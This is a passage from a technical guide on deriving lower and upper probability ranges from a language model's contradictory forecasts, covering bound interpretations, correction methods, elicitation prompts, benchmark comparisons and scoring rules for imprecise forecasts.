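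### Reading the answers as bounds

Suppose the overseer reads answers of 0.6 for A and 0.7 for not-A as upper bounds. If not-A has a probability of at most 0.7, A has a probability of at least 0.3, so the probability of A is between 0.3 and 0.6. The same answers can't both be lower bounds, because they sum to more than 1. Answers of 0.4 for A and 0.3 for not-A can't both be upper bounds, because they sum to less than 1. Read as lower bounds, they put the probability of A between 0.4 and 0.7.

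For an event and its negation, the sum of the two forecasts therefore determines which interpretation is possible, whatever the forecasts were meant to represent. The width of the range is the distance between that sum and 1.

The lower-bound reading fits the model's answers better. The model gave prices of 0.4 for a ticket on A and 0.3 for a ticket on not-A, which are the most that someone with a range from 0.4 to 0.7 for A would pay. Its other prices, 0.6 and 0.7, are too high for an imprecise opinion, since someone with a range from 0.3 to 0.6 would pay at most 0.3 and 0.4.

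Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1999) explain in *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* that such a range would be the opinion of the bettor who makes the Dutch book, not of the forecaster who loses to the bettor. The bettor gains on average by selling a ticket on A for 0.6 if A's probability is below 0.6, and by selling a ticket on not-A for 0.7 if A's probability is above 0.3. Both sales are therefore favorable to a bettor who puts A's probability between 0.3 and 0.6.

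### Widening the answers until they agree

Another approach treats each answer as an interval of zero width and widens the intervals until some distribution satisfies all of them. If the overseer widens both merger answers by the same amount in each direction, they first become consistent when that amount reaches 0.15, their largest deviation from coherence. The only probability for A that then satisfies both intervals is 0.45, the same value that projection gives.

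Unequal widening also leaves a single point. The overseer could keep 0.6 for A and stretch the 0.7 for not-A down to 0.4, which leaves A at 0.6, or keep 0.7 for not-A and stretch the 0.6 for A down to 0.3, which leaves A at 0.3. De Bona and Finger (2014), in *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, call a widening dominant if narrowing any interval would require widening another. The dominant widenings for the merger together cover every value from 0.3 to 0.6, but each gives only one value, so the overseer gets a range only if they do not choose between them.

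Widening every answer equally makes even unproblematic answers imprecise. If the model also gave 0.8 to an event unrelated to the merger, that answer would become a range from 0.65 to 0.95, while the contradictory answers would end up precise. A dominant widening leaves the 0.8 unchanged.

However, some answers need widening even though they don't contradict any other single answer. In an example adapted from De Bona and Finger, a model gives a probability of 0.6 that a merger closes in the first half of the year, 0.5 that it closes in the second half, and 0.8 that it closes during the year. The forecasts for the two halves conflict because they sum to 1.1, while the 0.8 is compatible with either of them separately. But if the overseer lowers the two forecasts to 0.55 and 0.45, the probability for the year must be 1, so the overseer has to widen the 0.8 to a range from 0.8 to 1.

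### The same violation can give different widths

Potyka and Thimm, in *Consolidation of Probabilistic Knowledge Bases by Inconsistency Minimization*, keep all the distributions that violate the answers as little as possible. The result depends on how they combine the violations. A distribution that gives A a probability of π differs from the two merger answers by |π − 0.6| and |π − 0.3|. These differences add up to 0.3 for every π between 0.3 and 0.6 and to more elsewhere, so minimising the total keeps every π in that range. Minimising the larger difference, or the sum of squares, keeps only 0.45.

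They prove that with squared differences, all the least-violating distributions have the same deviation on every question. So for questions like those about the merger, each question asked gets a single probability, and ranges can remain only for other questions.

Betting losses don't identify the right width either, because the guaranteed loss depends on how the stakes are limited. It is the largest deviation, 0.15, when the stakes sum to 1, but De Bona and Finger show that it is the total deviation, 0.3, when no stake can exceed 1. They adapted the limit on each stake from a measure by the philosopher Julia Staffel, who allowed a bettor only to buy one ticket on an event, sell one or do neither. Some incoherent forecasters escape a Dutch book under that restriction, so De Bona and Finger allow fractional stakes.

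Philosophers developed such measures to measure how far a person falls short of coherence, not how much the person leaves undecided. Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, describes a common complaint that incoherent opinions are needlessly bad at jobs such as guiding action. An opinion can guide action badly without being imprecise.

### Envelopes

An envelope records the lowest and highest probability that several complete distributions give each event. *Nearly-Linear uncertainty measures* (2019) presents this as a prudent choice for someone who doesn't know which of several probabilities is right, for example because they come from different experts. Each merger answer implies a complete distribution, with A at 0.6 or 0.3, so the envelope for A is again 0.3 to 0.6. An envelope of coherent distributions is always coherent, so it needs no repair.

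An envelope of repeated answers is less useful, because it grows with the number of repetitions. Suppose a model's answers are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.10, about the variation that Yamin and colleagues found in medical diagnosis. Two answers will span 0.11 on average, five will span 0.23 and twenty will span 0.37. Asking more often would widen the overseer's range even though the model's information stayed the same. It is better to average the repeated answers to each wording and then take the envelope of the averages.

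An envelope across models measures how much they disagree. It can be too narrow if the models learned the same mistake from similar training data.

### ε-contamination and likelihood

ε-contamination starts with one distribution, p, and mixes it with an arbitrary distribution, q, in proportion ε:

(1 − ε)p + εq.

The credal set contains every mixture (1 − ε)p + εq, where p is the forecast and q can be any probability distribution. If p gives the merger a probability of 0.45 and ε is 0.2, the lowest probability in the set is 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36 and the highest is 0.36 + 0.2 = 0.56. The method suits an overseer who mostly trusts a forecast but suspects it could be wrong in ways that are hard to specify. The overseer still has to choose ε, which is the width of the range.

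Incoherent answers can supply a value for ε. Answers of 0.4 and 0.3 leave 0.3 unassigned, so ε is 0.3, and dividing each answer by their total, 0.7, gives p. The range for the outcome given 0.4 is then 0.4 to 0.7, the same as when the answers are read as lower bounds. If the answers sum to more than 1 and serve as upper bounds for n exclusive outcomes, ε is the excess divided by n − 1. For the merger, ε is again 0.3, and the range for A is 0.3 to 0.6.

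This calculation does not always work. In an example from Schervish and colleagues, three exclusive outcomes have prices of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. These sum to 1.5, and the excess of 0.5 gives an ε of 0.25. But every upper bound in a contamination model must be at least ε, and the third price is below 0.25.

In *Efficient Credal Prediction Through Decalibration*, Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026) note that there is no consensus on how to construct credal sets. They base the width of the set on data instead of contradictions. They shift a trained classifier's score for one class up or down, which raises or lowers the probability of that class in every case. They stop when the likelihood, the probability that the shifted model gives to the observed training labels, has fallen to a chosen fraction of its original value. The stopping points in the two directions give the bounds on the class's probability.

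An overseer could adapt this to resolved forecasts. Suppose a model gave each of 20 similar mergers a 0.6 probability of closing, and 12 closed. With a likelihood fraction of 0.15, the range for another such merger is about 0.38 to 0.79. If the model had made the same forecast for 200 mergers and 120 had closed, the range would be about 0.53 to 0.67. More evidence narrows this range, but it may not change a range based on contradictions.

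### The procedure as linear programs

With more than two or three related questions, the overseer needs a computer. The program assigns an unknown probability to each logically possible combination of outcomes, with all of them non-negative and summing to 1. The probability of an event E, written P(E), is the sum over the combinations in which E happens. Each question i has a lower bound lᵢ and an upper bound uᵢ, which are equal if the model gave a point, and the program may widen these by aᵢ and bᵢ:

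lᵢ − aᵢ ≤ P(Eᵢ) ≤ uᵢ + bᵢ.

The calculation has three steps.

1. Set every aᵢ and bᵢ to zero and look for a solution. If one exists, the bounds avoid sure loss, and the overseer can go straight to step 3.
2. Otherwise, find the smallest total widening that makes a solution possible. Keep that total as a limit, but let the program divide it between the questions in any way.
3. For each event of interest, find the lowest and highest P(E) that the constraints allow. This is the natural extension.

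For example, the answers could be 0.8 for the regulator's approval, 0.7 for the shareholders' approval and 0.2 for closing, which requires both. These answers fail step 1 because the first two imply a probability of at least 0.5 for closing. The minimum total widening in step 2 is 0.3. Step 3 then gives 0.5 to 0.8 for the regulator, 0.4 to 0.7 for the shareholders and 0.2 to 0.5 for closing.

The credal set that gives these ranges also gives a probability of exactly zero to the regulator and the shareholders both refusing, so it is less cautious than the ranges suggest. In any distribution, the two approval probabilities minus the probability of closing equal 1 minus the probability that both refuse. In the model's answers, that quantity is 1.3. The smallest widening lowers it only to 1, so the probability that both refuse has to be zero. Projection has the same defect. An overseer can avoid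 it by allowing more than the minimum widening. For example, a total widening of 0.4 would allow a probability of up to 0.1 that both refuse.

De Bona and Finger report that column generation, which adds combinations to the program only as needed, can handle thousands of probabilities. *A further step for efficient corrections of inconsistent probabilistic data sets* (Baioletti and Capotorti, 2023) uses a different type of optimisation to avoid exponential growth in memory requirements.

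### Correcting bounds that conflict

The model may have given ranges instead of single probabilities, and these can conflict too. Quaeghebeur's *Characterizing coherence, correcting incoherence* proposes a cautious correction for lower bounds. It finds every coherent set of lower bounds that never exceeds the stated ones and in which no bound can be raised without lowering another. Each corrected bound is the lowest value that bound takes across these sets.

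If the model had stated 0.6 and 0.7 as lower bounds for A and not-A, the candidates would be all the pairs that sum to 1, from (0.3, 0.7) to (0.6, 0.4). The lowest values are 0.3 for A and 0.4 for not-A, so the probability of A lies between 0.3 and 0.6. Under this method, greater incoherence never leads to a narrower result. Quaeghebeur recommends it when the person who gave the bounds cannot help correct them. An overseer can usually ask a language model again, and should probably do so before correcting its bounds automatically.

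Capotorti, Regoli and Vattari (2009), in *On the use of a new discrepancy measure to correct incoherent assessments*, correct upper and lower bounds together. They fix one bound at a time, find the nearest coherent probabilities and take the envelope of all the results. One of their examples could describe a merger that two regulators might oppose:

| Probability of closing if | Stated range | Corrected range |
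|---|---|---|
| The first regulator objects | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.12 to 0.41 |
| The second regulator objects | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.26 to 0.54 |
| At least one objects | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.49 to 0.65 |

The ranges in the first two rows allow at most about 0.52 in the last row, so the stated ranges conflict. The correction widens the first two ranges but narrows the last from 0.20 to 0.16, so contradictory answers don't always produce wider ranges. If the model gives points instead of ranges, this method also returns points. For the original merger answers, it gives 0.445, the same as the logarithmic repair.

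### Several outcomes

The bounds become much less informative when the model overstates the probabilities of several mutually exclusive outcomes. If the overseer reads the answers as upper bounds, the lower bound for each outcome is its answer minus the amount by which the sum of all the answers exceeds 1, or zero if that is negative. In Kotawala's example of the largest AI startup IPO, the four answers summed to 2.50. The excess of 1.50 is larger than any probability, so every lower bound is zero.

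The methods that agreed for the merger also diverge. Suppose the four answers are 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5.

| Method | Merger, answers 0.6 and 0.7 | Outcome given 0.9 | Outcome given 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bounds | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.9 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Lower bounds, corrected by Quaeghebeur's method | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| ε-contamination from upper bounds | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.9 | 0 to 0.5 |
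| Smallest equal widening | 0.45 | 0.525 | 0.125 |

Depending on the method, the outcome given 0.9 ends up with a precise probability, a broad range or a vacuous one.

Small errors can have the same effect. If a model overstates each of ten outcomes by 0.05, the excess is 0.5, and any outcome given a probability below 0.5 gets a lower bound of zero. For long lists, it is more useful to ask for all the probabilities in one chat, repeat this with several wordings and take the envelope. If an outcome gets 0.50, 0.40 and 0.55 in three lists, its range is 0.40 to 0.55. This range may be too narrow, because listing the outcomes together makes the numbers add up without giving the model more information.

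### Incoherence as evidence of imprecision

A range can be misleading when a contradiction comes from bias rather than missing information. Suppose a model's information supports a probability of exactly 0.45 for the merger, but the model adds 0.15 to the probability of every statement it judges. It will answer 0.6 that the merger will happen and 0.7 that it won't. These answers give a range of 0.3 to 0.6 for the merger, but subtracting 0.15 from each answer would be better because it would recover the 0.45.

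Random noise causes a similar problem. If noise produced the contradiction, more sampling would shrink the range even though nobody had learned anything about the merger.

Conversely, a coherent model can be ignorant. A model with no information about the two companies may answer 0.5 to both questions, which produces a range of zero width. The models in Potash's experiment almost always passed the simplest checks, so an overseer who used those checks to measure imprecision would conclude that the models had nearly precise opinions about everything. Asking both merger questions in one chat might also remove the contradiction, and therefore the range, without changing the evidence.

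Incoherence is a useful warning that information may be missing, but it doesn't measure how much is missing. Larger gaps went with larger errors in Potash's experiment, and Andrews and Sarkar found more incoherence in forecasts of stock returns years ahead than in next-day forecasts. But the incoherence was still small at ten years, even though nobody can know how volatile a stock will be by then.

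### What would justify a range

An overseer can gather evidence on whether a contradiction reflects imprecision. The first step is to rule out noise by averaging repeated answers and checking that the contradiction remains.

Control questions with known probabilities can then reveal bias. For example, the prompt could describe a dispute that a fair coin will settle, and separate chats could each ask for the probability of one result. The model has all the information it needs, so any contradiction comes from how it answers. If the two probabilities sum to 1.25 on average across many such controls, bias could explain most of the merger's excess of 0.30.

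The range should also change only in response to relevant evidence, which may narrow it, or widen it if the evidence is mixed. GPT-OSS-120B became more incoherent when Andrews and Sarkar added casual notes to the prompt, so a range based on that model's contradictions would partly measure its sensitivity to irrelevant remarks.

The model's explanations can also help show whether the range reflects a real gap in its reasoning. It does if the 0.6 rests on the companies' strong finances, the 0.3 rests on the regulator's record, and the model gives no way to weigh these when prompted with both. Comparing forecasts on resolved questions with the outcomes can then show whether wider ranges go with larger errors.

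If the merger answers pass these checks, the range from 0.3 to 0.6 is a reasonable description of an imprecise opinion. Until then, the overseer can report the range but should label it as the spread between two answers, not as the model's lower and upper probabilities.

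## Asking a model for lower and upper probabilities

An overseer who wants a range can ask the model directly for the lowest and highest defensible probabilities instead of building the range from contradictory answers. Researchers have asked people for such ranges since at least 1982, and their studies show which ways of asking work and which mistakes to expect.

### Eliciting ranges from people

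The definitions of lower and upper probability suggest asking people for their buying and selling prices for a ticket on the merger, but those prices also depend on how people feel about uncertainty. *Buying and Selling Prices under Risk, Ambiguity and Conflict* (Smithson, 2009) compared bets with known probabilities, bets with only a range of probabilities, and bets with conflicting probability assessments. Participants valued the bets with known probabilities most, even when the expected payoffs were equal. A low buying price may therefore reflect a dislike of uncertainty as well as an opinion about the event.

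Lower and upper probabilities can be found by asking someone to compare events instead of naming betting prices. Suppose they can choose between winning a prize if the merger closes and winning the same prize if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 is red. If they prefer to bet on the merger when the urn has up to 30 red balls, prefer the urn when it has 60 or more, and cannot choose in between, their lower and upper probabilities for the merger closing are 0.3 and 0.6. A comparison can also be useful without numbers. If someone judges the merger more likely to close than a rival deal, every distribution in their credal set ranks the two events that way, however wide the range for each.

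The most obvious method is to ask for the two bounds. Smithson, in *Elicitation*, calls this problematic because the question includes no criterion for choosing them. One person may report the most extreme values they can imagine, while another reports only the values they consider fairly likely.

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) asks people for the lowest plausible probability of each event, then the highest, then a best estimate. The bounds come first so that people consider the evidence in both directions before settling on a number. Participants answer alone, discuss the group's answers, and then answer again. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, 76 people in eight groups used it remotely to estimate 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. When the unknown is a quantity, such as next year's coral cover, IDEA also asks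 how confident the person is that the true value lies in the range. This produces a prediction interval rather than a range of probabilities.

### A survey of climate scientists

Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009), in *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, asked scientists about five possible changes, including the melting of the Greenland ice sheet and the dieback of the Amazon rainforest. Because data were scarce and models disagreed, the researchers let the scientists give probability ranges. They aimed to rule out the probabilities that conflicted with an expert's opinion, rather than find the one that fitted it best.

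Each expert filled in an interactive questionnaire. They first said whether the change was more likely than not to be triggered. They then went through a list of verbal labels for probabilities and marked the ones they would reject. After that, they gave cautious lower and upper bounds. The software checked these against the earlier answers, and the experts could revise them afterwards. Experts could also decline to give probabilities, and nine of the 52 declined altogether, which left 43.

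A third of the ranges covered at least half of the interval from 0 to 1, but the lower bounds still changed a lot with the amount of warming. Experts gave a lower probability of zero in 71% of cases for low warming, 33% for medium warming and 10% for warming above 4 °C. When Kriegler and colleagues combined the ranges under very cautious assumptions, the probability of triggering at least one of the five changes was at least 0.16 for medium warming and at least 0.56 for high warming. The upper bound was 1 in both cases, which gave policymakers no information, but the lower bound of 0.56 for high warming showed that the experts did not regard these events as remote.

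People make more mistakes when nothing checks their answers. *The World Cup Football Revisited* (Álvarez Reyero and Miranda, 2023) describes a betting competition in which 50 people gave lower and upper probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss in each match of the 2022 tournament. Of the 2,143 predictions, 78.5% avoided sure loss, but only 52.8% were coherent in Walley's stricter sense. For example, ranges of 0.5 to 0.7 for a win, 0.2 to 0.3 for a draw and 0.2 to 0.3 for a loss avoid sure loss but are not coherent. A draw and a loss together have a probability of at least 0.4, so the upper bound for a win should be 0.6.

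The participants gave more point probabilities as the tournament went on, but the ranges they gave stayed about 0.2 wide. Some may have been adding a margin to a point estimate out of habit, and a language model could easily do the same.

### Four prompts for a language model

In *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities* (2026), Yang, Muandet and colleagues adapt these ideas to language models. They distinguish first-order uncertainty, which comes from the question itself (for example, when an ambiguous question has several correct answers), from second-order uncertainty, which comes from what the model does not know. They use one prompt for the first kind and three for the second.

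The betting prompt elicits point probabilities. The model gives the highest price it would pay for a ticket on each candidate answer. Each ticket pays $1 if its answer is correct, and the prices must sum to exactly $1. A program checks the sum and prompts the model again if the sum is wrong. Uncertainty is measured by the entropy of the prices, which is highest when they are all equal.

The interval prompt requests a lower and an upper probability for each answer. It defines the lower probability as "the smallest probability you consider plausible" and the upper probability as the largest one the model considers "defensible". The lower probabilities must not sum to more than 1. As before, a program repeats the request until the response meets this condition.

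The credal prompt elicits one probability per answer from each of several models, or from the same model several times. The bounds for each answer are the lowest and highest of these probabilities, and for a single model the gap between them mostly reflects variation between runs. The prompt is worded to elicit how likely an answer is to be given as a response, so an overseer would have to reword it to elicit the probability that an event will happen.

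Under the possibility prompt, the model rates from 0 (impossible) to 1 (fully plausible) how plausible each answer is, and how plausible it is that the correct answer is not listed. The scores don't have to add up to a fixed total. A program divides them all by the largest, so at least one answer always scores 1. This suits questions with an incomplete list of answers, because the model can give "something else" a high score without having to give the listed answers lower ones.

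*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) tried another format, which asks for five weighted estimates of the same probability and averages them. The weighted estimates form a distribution over probabilities, which the averaging reduces to a point. An overseer could instead keep the lowest and highest estimates as bounds, but asking for five estimates may itself create some of the spread.

### Measuring the width

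Yang and colleagues reduce each set of ranges to a single score, maximum mean imprecision. It is the largest gap between the upper and lower probability of any event, including combined events such as "the answer is B or C". For a single answer, it is the upper probability minus the lower. For a whole question, the number of combinations doubles with each additional answer, so they use 1 minus the sum of the lower probabilities, which is simpler to compute and never smaller than the true score.

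Suppose an overseer asks what will have happened to the merger by 31 December, and the model gives these answers to the four prompts:

| Prompt | Closed | Called off | Still pending | Measure of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.35 | Entropy 1.05, out of a possible 1.10 |
| Interval | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 1 − (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.4 |
| Credal, three runs | 0.40, 0.45, 0.50 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.25 | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 1 − (0.40 + 0.20 + 0.25) = 0.15 |
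| Possibility, after division | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Second-highest score, 0.75 |

The exact score in the interval row is 0.3, which is the width of the range for closing, so the simpler figure of 0.4 is a little too high.

The possibility scores can also serve as upper probabilities. The upper probability of closing is then 1, and the lower probability is 1 minus the highest score among the other outcomes, which gives 0.25. For any event, a possibility function gives either an upper probability of 1 or a lower probability of 0. It can therefore represent "at least 0.25" or "at most 0.75" but not "between 0.3 and 0.6", which makes it a poor fit for most forecasts.

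The automatic check on the interval prompt is weak. A set of ranges avoids sure loss only if the lower probabilities sum to at most 1 and the upper probabilities sum to at least 1. Yang and colleagues check only the lower probabilities, because their score for a whole question does not use the upper ones. If a model gave each of the three merger outcomes a range of 0.1 to 0.2, the ranges would pass, although no probability distribution fits them. The program would record a width of 0.7, which would make a contradiction look like great ignorance. An overseer using the ranges needs both checks and, preferably, natural extension to tighten any bound that is too loose.

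### Separating ambiguity from ignorance

A measure of ignorance is hard to test because nobody knows how ignorant a model really is. Yang and colleagues therefore designed a task that let them control this ignorance. They showed GPT-5 mini examples of words before and after a hidden transformation and asked it to transform a new word. The transformation moved each letter 13 places through the alphabet, then moved the last letter to the front. It also made each letter of the result lower case with some probability, so several outputs were equally acceptable.

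With 80 examples in the prompt, the researchers raised the probability of lower-case letters from 0 to 0.5, which makes the answer more ambiguous without hiding the rule. The entropy of the betting prices rose steadily, as did the uncertainty implied by plain confidence (1 minus the model's stated confidence in its answer). The widths from the interval and credal prompts hardly changed, while possibility scores were somewhat more sensitive.

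Adding examples reduces the model's ignorance of the rule but not the ambiguity of the question. As the number of examples grew to 80, the model made fewer errors and its intervals narrowed at about the same rate. Plain confidence did not improve. On this task, the interval prompt therefore separated the model's ignorance from the question's ambiguity.

### Results for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

The researchers then tested whether a model's ranges tend to be wider when its answers to real questions are wrong. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They took 200 questions from each of three datasets: MMLU-Pro, which is multiple choice, and MAQA and AmbigQA, which are open-ended. They used only unambiguous questions from the last two, and repeated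 each experiment five times.

| Method | GPT-5: MMLU-Pro | GPT-5: MAQA | GPT-5: AmbigQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro: MMLU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro: MAQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro: AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Confidence in the best of four listed answers | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Interval | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
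| Credal, five runs | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Possibility | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

For GPT-5, plain confidence did about as well as the interval prompt, with differences of about 0.01 or less, no larger than the variation between repetitions. For Gemini, the interval prompt had a clearer advantage of 0.04 to 0.05. Part of that advantage disappears if the model first lists four possible answers and then gives its confidence in the best one. The credal method was best for GPT-5 on all three datasets but worst in the table for Gemini on AmbigQA. DINCO, which divides confidence by the total for competing answers, scored between 0.52 and 0.71. It aims to correct the size of the probabilities, and AUROC measures only their order.

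The case for the newer prompts is stronger when questions are ambiguous. The betting prompt detected ambiguity best, and on MAQA it did much better than asking the model how likely the question was to be ambiguous. Multiplying the betting score by the interval score predicted errors on ambiguous questions better than the existing methods did.

The interval and possibility prompts take about as much compute as asking for plain confidence. They take less than half as much as the one existing method that separates the two kinds of uncertainty, which generates many clarified versions of each question. The credal method takes more compute than these prompts because it needs five runs.

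Yang and colleagues also tested which decision rule best matched the answers the models chose. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, Γ-maximin picks the answer with the highest lower probability. That rule matched the models' choices on AmbigQA more often than picking the highest upper probability, the highest point probability or the highest probability averaged over clarified versions of the question. This is not evidence enough that the models reason cautiously, because a model may give a high lower bound to whichever answer it already favours.

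### Why quiz results may not carry over to forecasts

A model with complete knowledge makes no mistakes on a quiz, so a good measure of ignorance should predict errors there. But *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) points out that real-world events can have irreducible randomness, whereas uncertainty about a quiz answer mostly reflects missing knowledge. A forecaster who knows that a coin is fair should give heads a range of 0.5 to 0.5, but will still be wrong half the time if forced to pick a side. Narrow ranges can therefore accompany many wrong predictions, and a high AUROC on quiz questions does not show that a range of 0.3 to 0.6 for a merger has the right width or position.

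Yang and colleagues assume that the model's stated uncertainty is approximately rational and that the model interprets the prompts correctly. They acknowledge that nobody can fully verify this. A model can produce two numbers in the requested format even if nothing in it corresponds to a lower and an upper probability. The stated range may then be a point estimate with a standard margin on either side.

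### Methods that use the model's weights

An overseer who can run and train a model can also get a range in ways that do not depend on what the model writes about its own uncertainty.

Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, train five adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a fixed model. Each adapter is trained on a different resample of the same data, with different settings, and assigns a probability to every candidate answer. The lowest and highest probabilities for each answer become its bounds. The system returns a single answer only if that answer's lower probability exceeds the upper probability of every other answer. This rule, called interval dominance, needs no threshold chosen by hand. If the ranges for two answers are 0.55 to 0.70 and 0.20 to 0.40, the system returns the first. If the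 second range reached 0.60, it would return both.

For open-ended questions, the system groups possible answers by meaning, so that two phrasings of one answer count as one answer. It cannot write out every possible answer, so it adds the probability of the unwritten ones to the upper bound of each group. The gap between the bounds is therefore wider when the system has explored few answers.

The researchers tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, the models gave a single answer 73% to 91% of the time and were right in 89% to 98% of those cases. On conversational questions about a passage, they gave a single answer 31% to 48% of the time. That share fell to between 4% and 8% when the researchers replaced the passage with a wrong one.

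Much of this benefit comes from having five adapters, even if their answers are averaged instead of kept as a range. For the Gemma model, the credal score detected wrong answers to conversational questions with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.81 for the entropy of the adapters' average. Both scored 0.94 on one of the multiple-choice datasets. The range helped more in detecting wrong passages. In one test it scored 0.88, compared with 0.72 for the best score based on averaging, although averaging did better for the Qwen model. The adapters also share one underlying model, so they can all make the same mistake if that model learned it, and the system takes five times as much computation to run.

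Random-set language models instead assign probability to sets of possible next words without dividing it among the members. Applied to the merger, such a model might assign 0.3 to closing, 0.4 to not closing, and 0.3 to the set containing both outcomes. The lower probability of closing is then 0.3, and the upper probability is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Because a single model can leave some probability undivided, it does not need an ensemble to express imprecision, but its developers have to build this ability into training.

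The likelihood-based method of Hofman and colleagues, which shifts a classifier's scores, also needs only one trained model. The width of its ranges depends on how much the data constrain the answer, which is closer to what an overseer wants to know than the disagreement among five runs or five adapters. But the method needs access to the classifier's scores and to labelled cases.

### A protocol for overseers

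Most overseers use a model through a chat window or a paid interface, so they have to rely on prompts. The following wording combines features of the human protocols with the interval prompt:

> Here is the evidence: [documents]. The event is: [event, deadline and the source that will settle it].
>
> 1. What are the strongest reasons the event might not happen? What is the lowest probability you could defend on this evidence?
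> 2. What are the strongest reasons it might happen? What is the highest probability you could defend?
> 3. What is your best single estimate?
> 4. What missing, conflicting or unclear information explains most of the gap between the two bounds?
>
> If the evidence supports no informative range, give 0 and 1 as the bounds.

In the prompt, the bounds come before the best estimate, as in IDEA, and the last line lets the model decline, as Kriegler and colleagues let their experts. The prompt contains no sample numbers, because a sample answer could pull both bounds towards it. The standard prompt in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), which was designed for point probabilities, shows 0.50 for both "No" and "Yes" as a format example.

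The overseer should make each request in a separate chat, without mentioning the decision that depends on the answer. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) follows a similar procedure for point probabilities, leaving actions and payoffs out of the prompt and averaging five answers. For ranges, the overseer should average the five lower bounds and the five upper bounds separately, instead of using the lowest and highest of all ten numbers.

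Next, the overseer asks for a range for the opposite event in another five chats. Filbry and colleagues kept the wording of such questions as close as possible to the original, which makes differences in the answers less likely to come from differences in phrasing. If the model gives 0.3 to 0.6 for closing, it should give 0.4 to 0.7 for not closing.

Suppose the model gives 0.2 to 0.5 instead, which implies 0.5 to 0.8 for closing. This range overlaps the 0.3 to 0.6 from the other chat, so together they avoid sure loss. Until the overseer finds out which answer is wrong, it is safer to report the full span, from 0.3 to 0.8. Natural extension would be a mistake here, because it would keep only the overlap, from 0.5 to 0.6, and a disagreement between chats would make the forecast look more precise. If the ranges do not overlap, the overseer should go back to testing for noise, wording effects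 and bias before using either.

Another check is to change the deadline. Both bounds for closing by 30 June should be no higher than the corresponding bounds for closing by 31 December.

To check whether the model just adds the same margin to every estimate, the overseer can ask for the probability of heads for two coins, one known to be fair and one whose bias could be anything. The model should give lower and upper probabilities close to 0.5 for the fair coin and a very wide range for the other. If it gives 0.4 to 0.6 for both, the width does not reflect the evidence, and the overseer should not report the model's ranges as measures of ignorance. The same test works with real evidence. Removing the regulator's preliminary findings from the merger file should usually widen the range, while removing a paragraph about the companies' logos should not change it.

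Finally, the overseer records why the range is wide, because the remedy depends on the reason. A record for the merger might read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Merger closes by 31 December, according to the companies' filings |
| Average range, five chats | 0.34 to 0.61 |
| Range implied by the opposite question, five chats | 0.30 to 0.64 |
| Reported range | 0.30 to 0.64 |
| Controls | Fair coin 0.50 to 0.50; unknown coin 0.05 to 0.95 |
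| Main reason for the width | Regulator has not said whether it will require the sale of a subsidiary |
| Other reasons | Few comparable mergers; sources disagree about the shareholders |
| What would narrow it | Regulator's preliminary decision, expected in September |

The overseer should take the main reason from the model's explanations only if it recurs across chats and the overseer can confirm it in the documents. If the reason is a missing decision, the overseer can wait, provided that waiting does little harm. If the deadline is unclear, the overseer can rewrite the question, and if sources conflict, the overseer can check them. If the explanations change from chat to chat while the numbers stay the same, the overseer should record the reason as unknown.

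## Scoring and checking imprecise forecasts

The Brier score measures the accuracy of point probabilities and gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Ranges have no equivalent, because under any single-number score a forecaster can sometimes misreport its range without getting a worse score. The overseer therefore has to judge ranges mostly by comparing them with outcomes over many questions.

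### A Brier score for ranges

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, extend the Brier score to lower and upper probabilities. Their rule scores the upper bound if the event happens and the lower bound if it does not:

(1 − upper bound)² if the event happens, and

(lower bound)² if it does not.

The rule always uses the bound that is closer to the outcome. For the merger, this gives the following scores, where lower is better:

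| Forecast that the merger closes | Score if it closes | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.3025 | 0.2025 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 |

Widening a range never lowers its score, and the vacuous range, from 0 to 1, gets a perfect score whatever happens. A forecaster who wants a good score should therefore always give that range.

No penalty for width, whatever its size, makes honest reporting the best strategy. If the penalty is 0.4 times the width, a forecaster who believes precisely 0.45 gets the best expected score by reporting a range of about 0.36 to 0.56. If the penalty is 0.5 times the width or more, the best report under any single distribution is a point. A forecaster whose opinion is 0.3 to 0.6 then has no distribution in the credal set under which reporting that range is best.

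### Why no score is strictly proper

Seidenfeld and colleagues proved that no real-valued score for ranges is strictly proper. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler prove a slightly more general version in *Scoring imprecise credences*. They assume that the score is a single number that depends only on the reported range and the outcome, and that it changes continuously, so a small change in either bound has a small effect. They also assume that a forecaster who finds one report acceptable accepts any other report that scores at least as well in every outcome. Strict propriety then means that the honest range is the only acceptable report.

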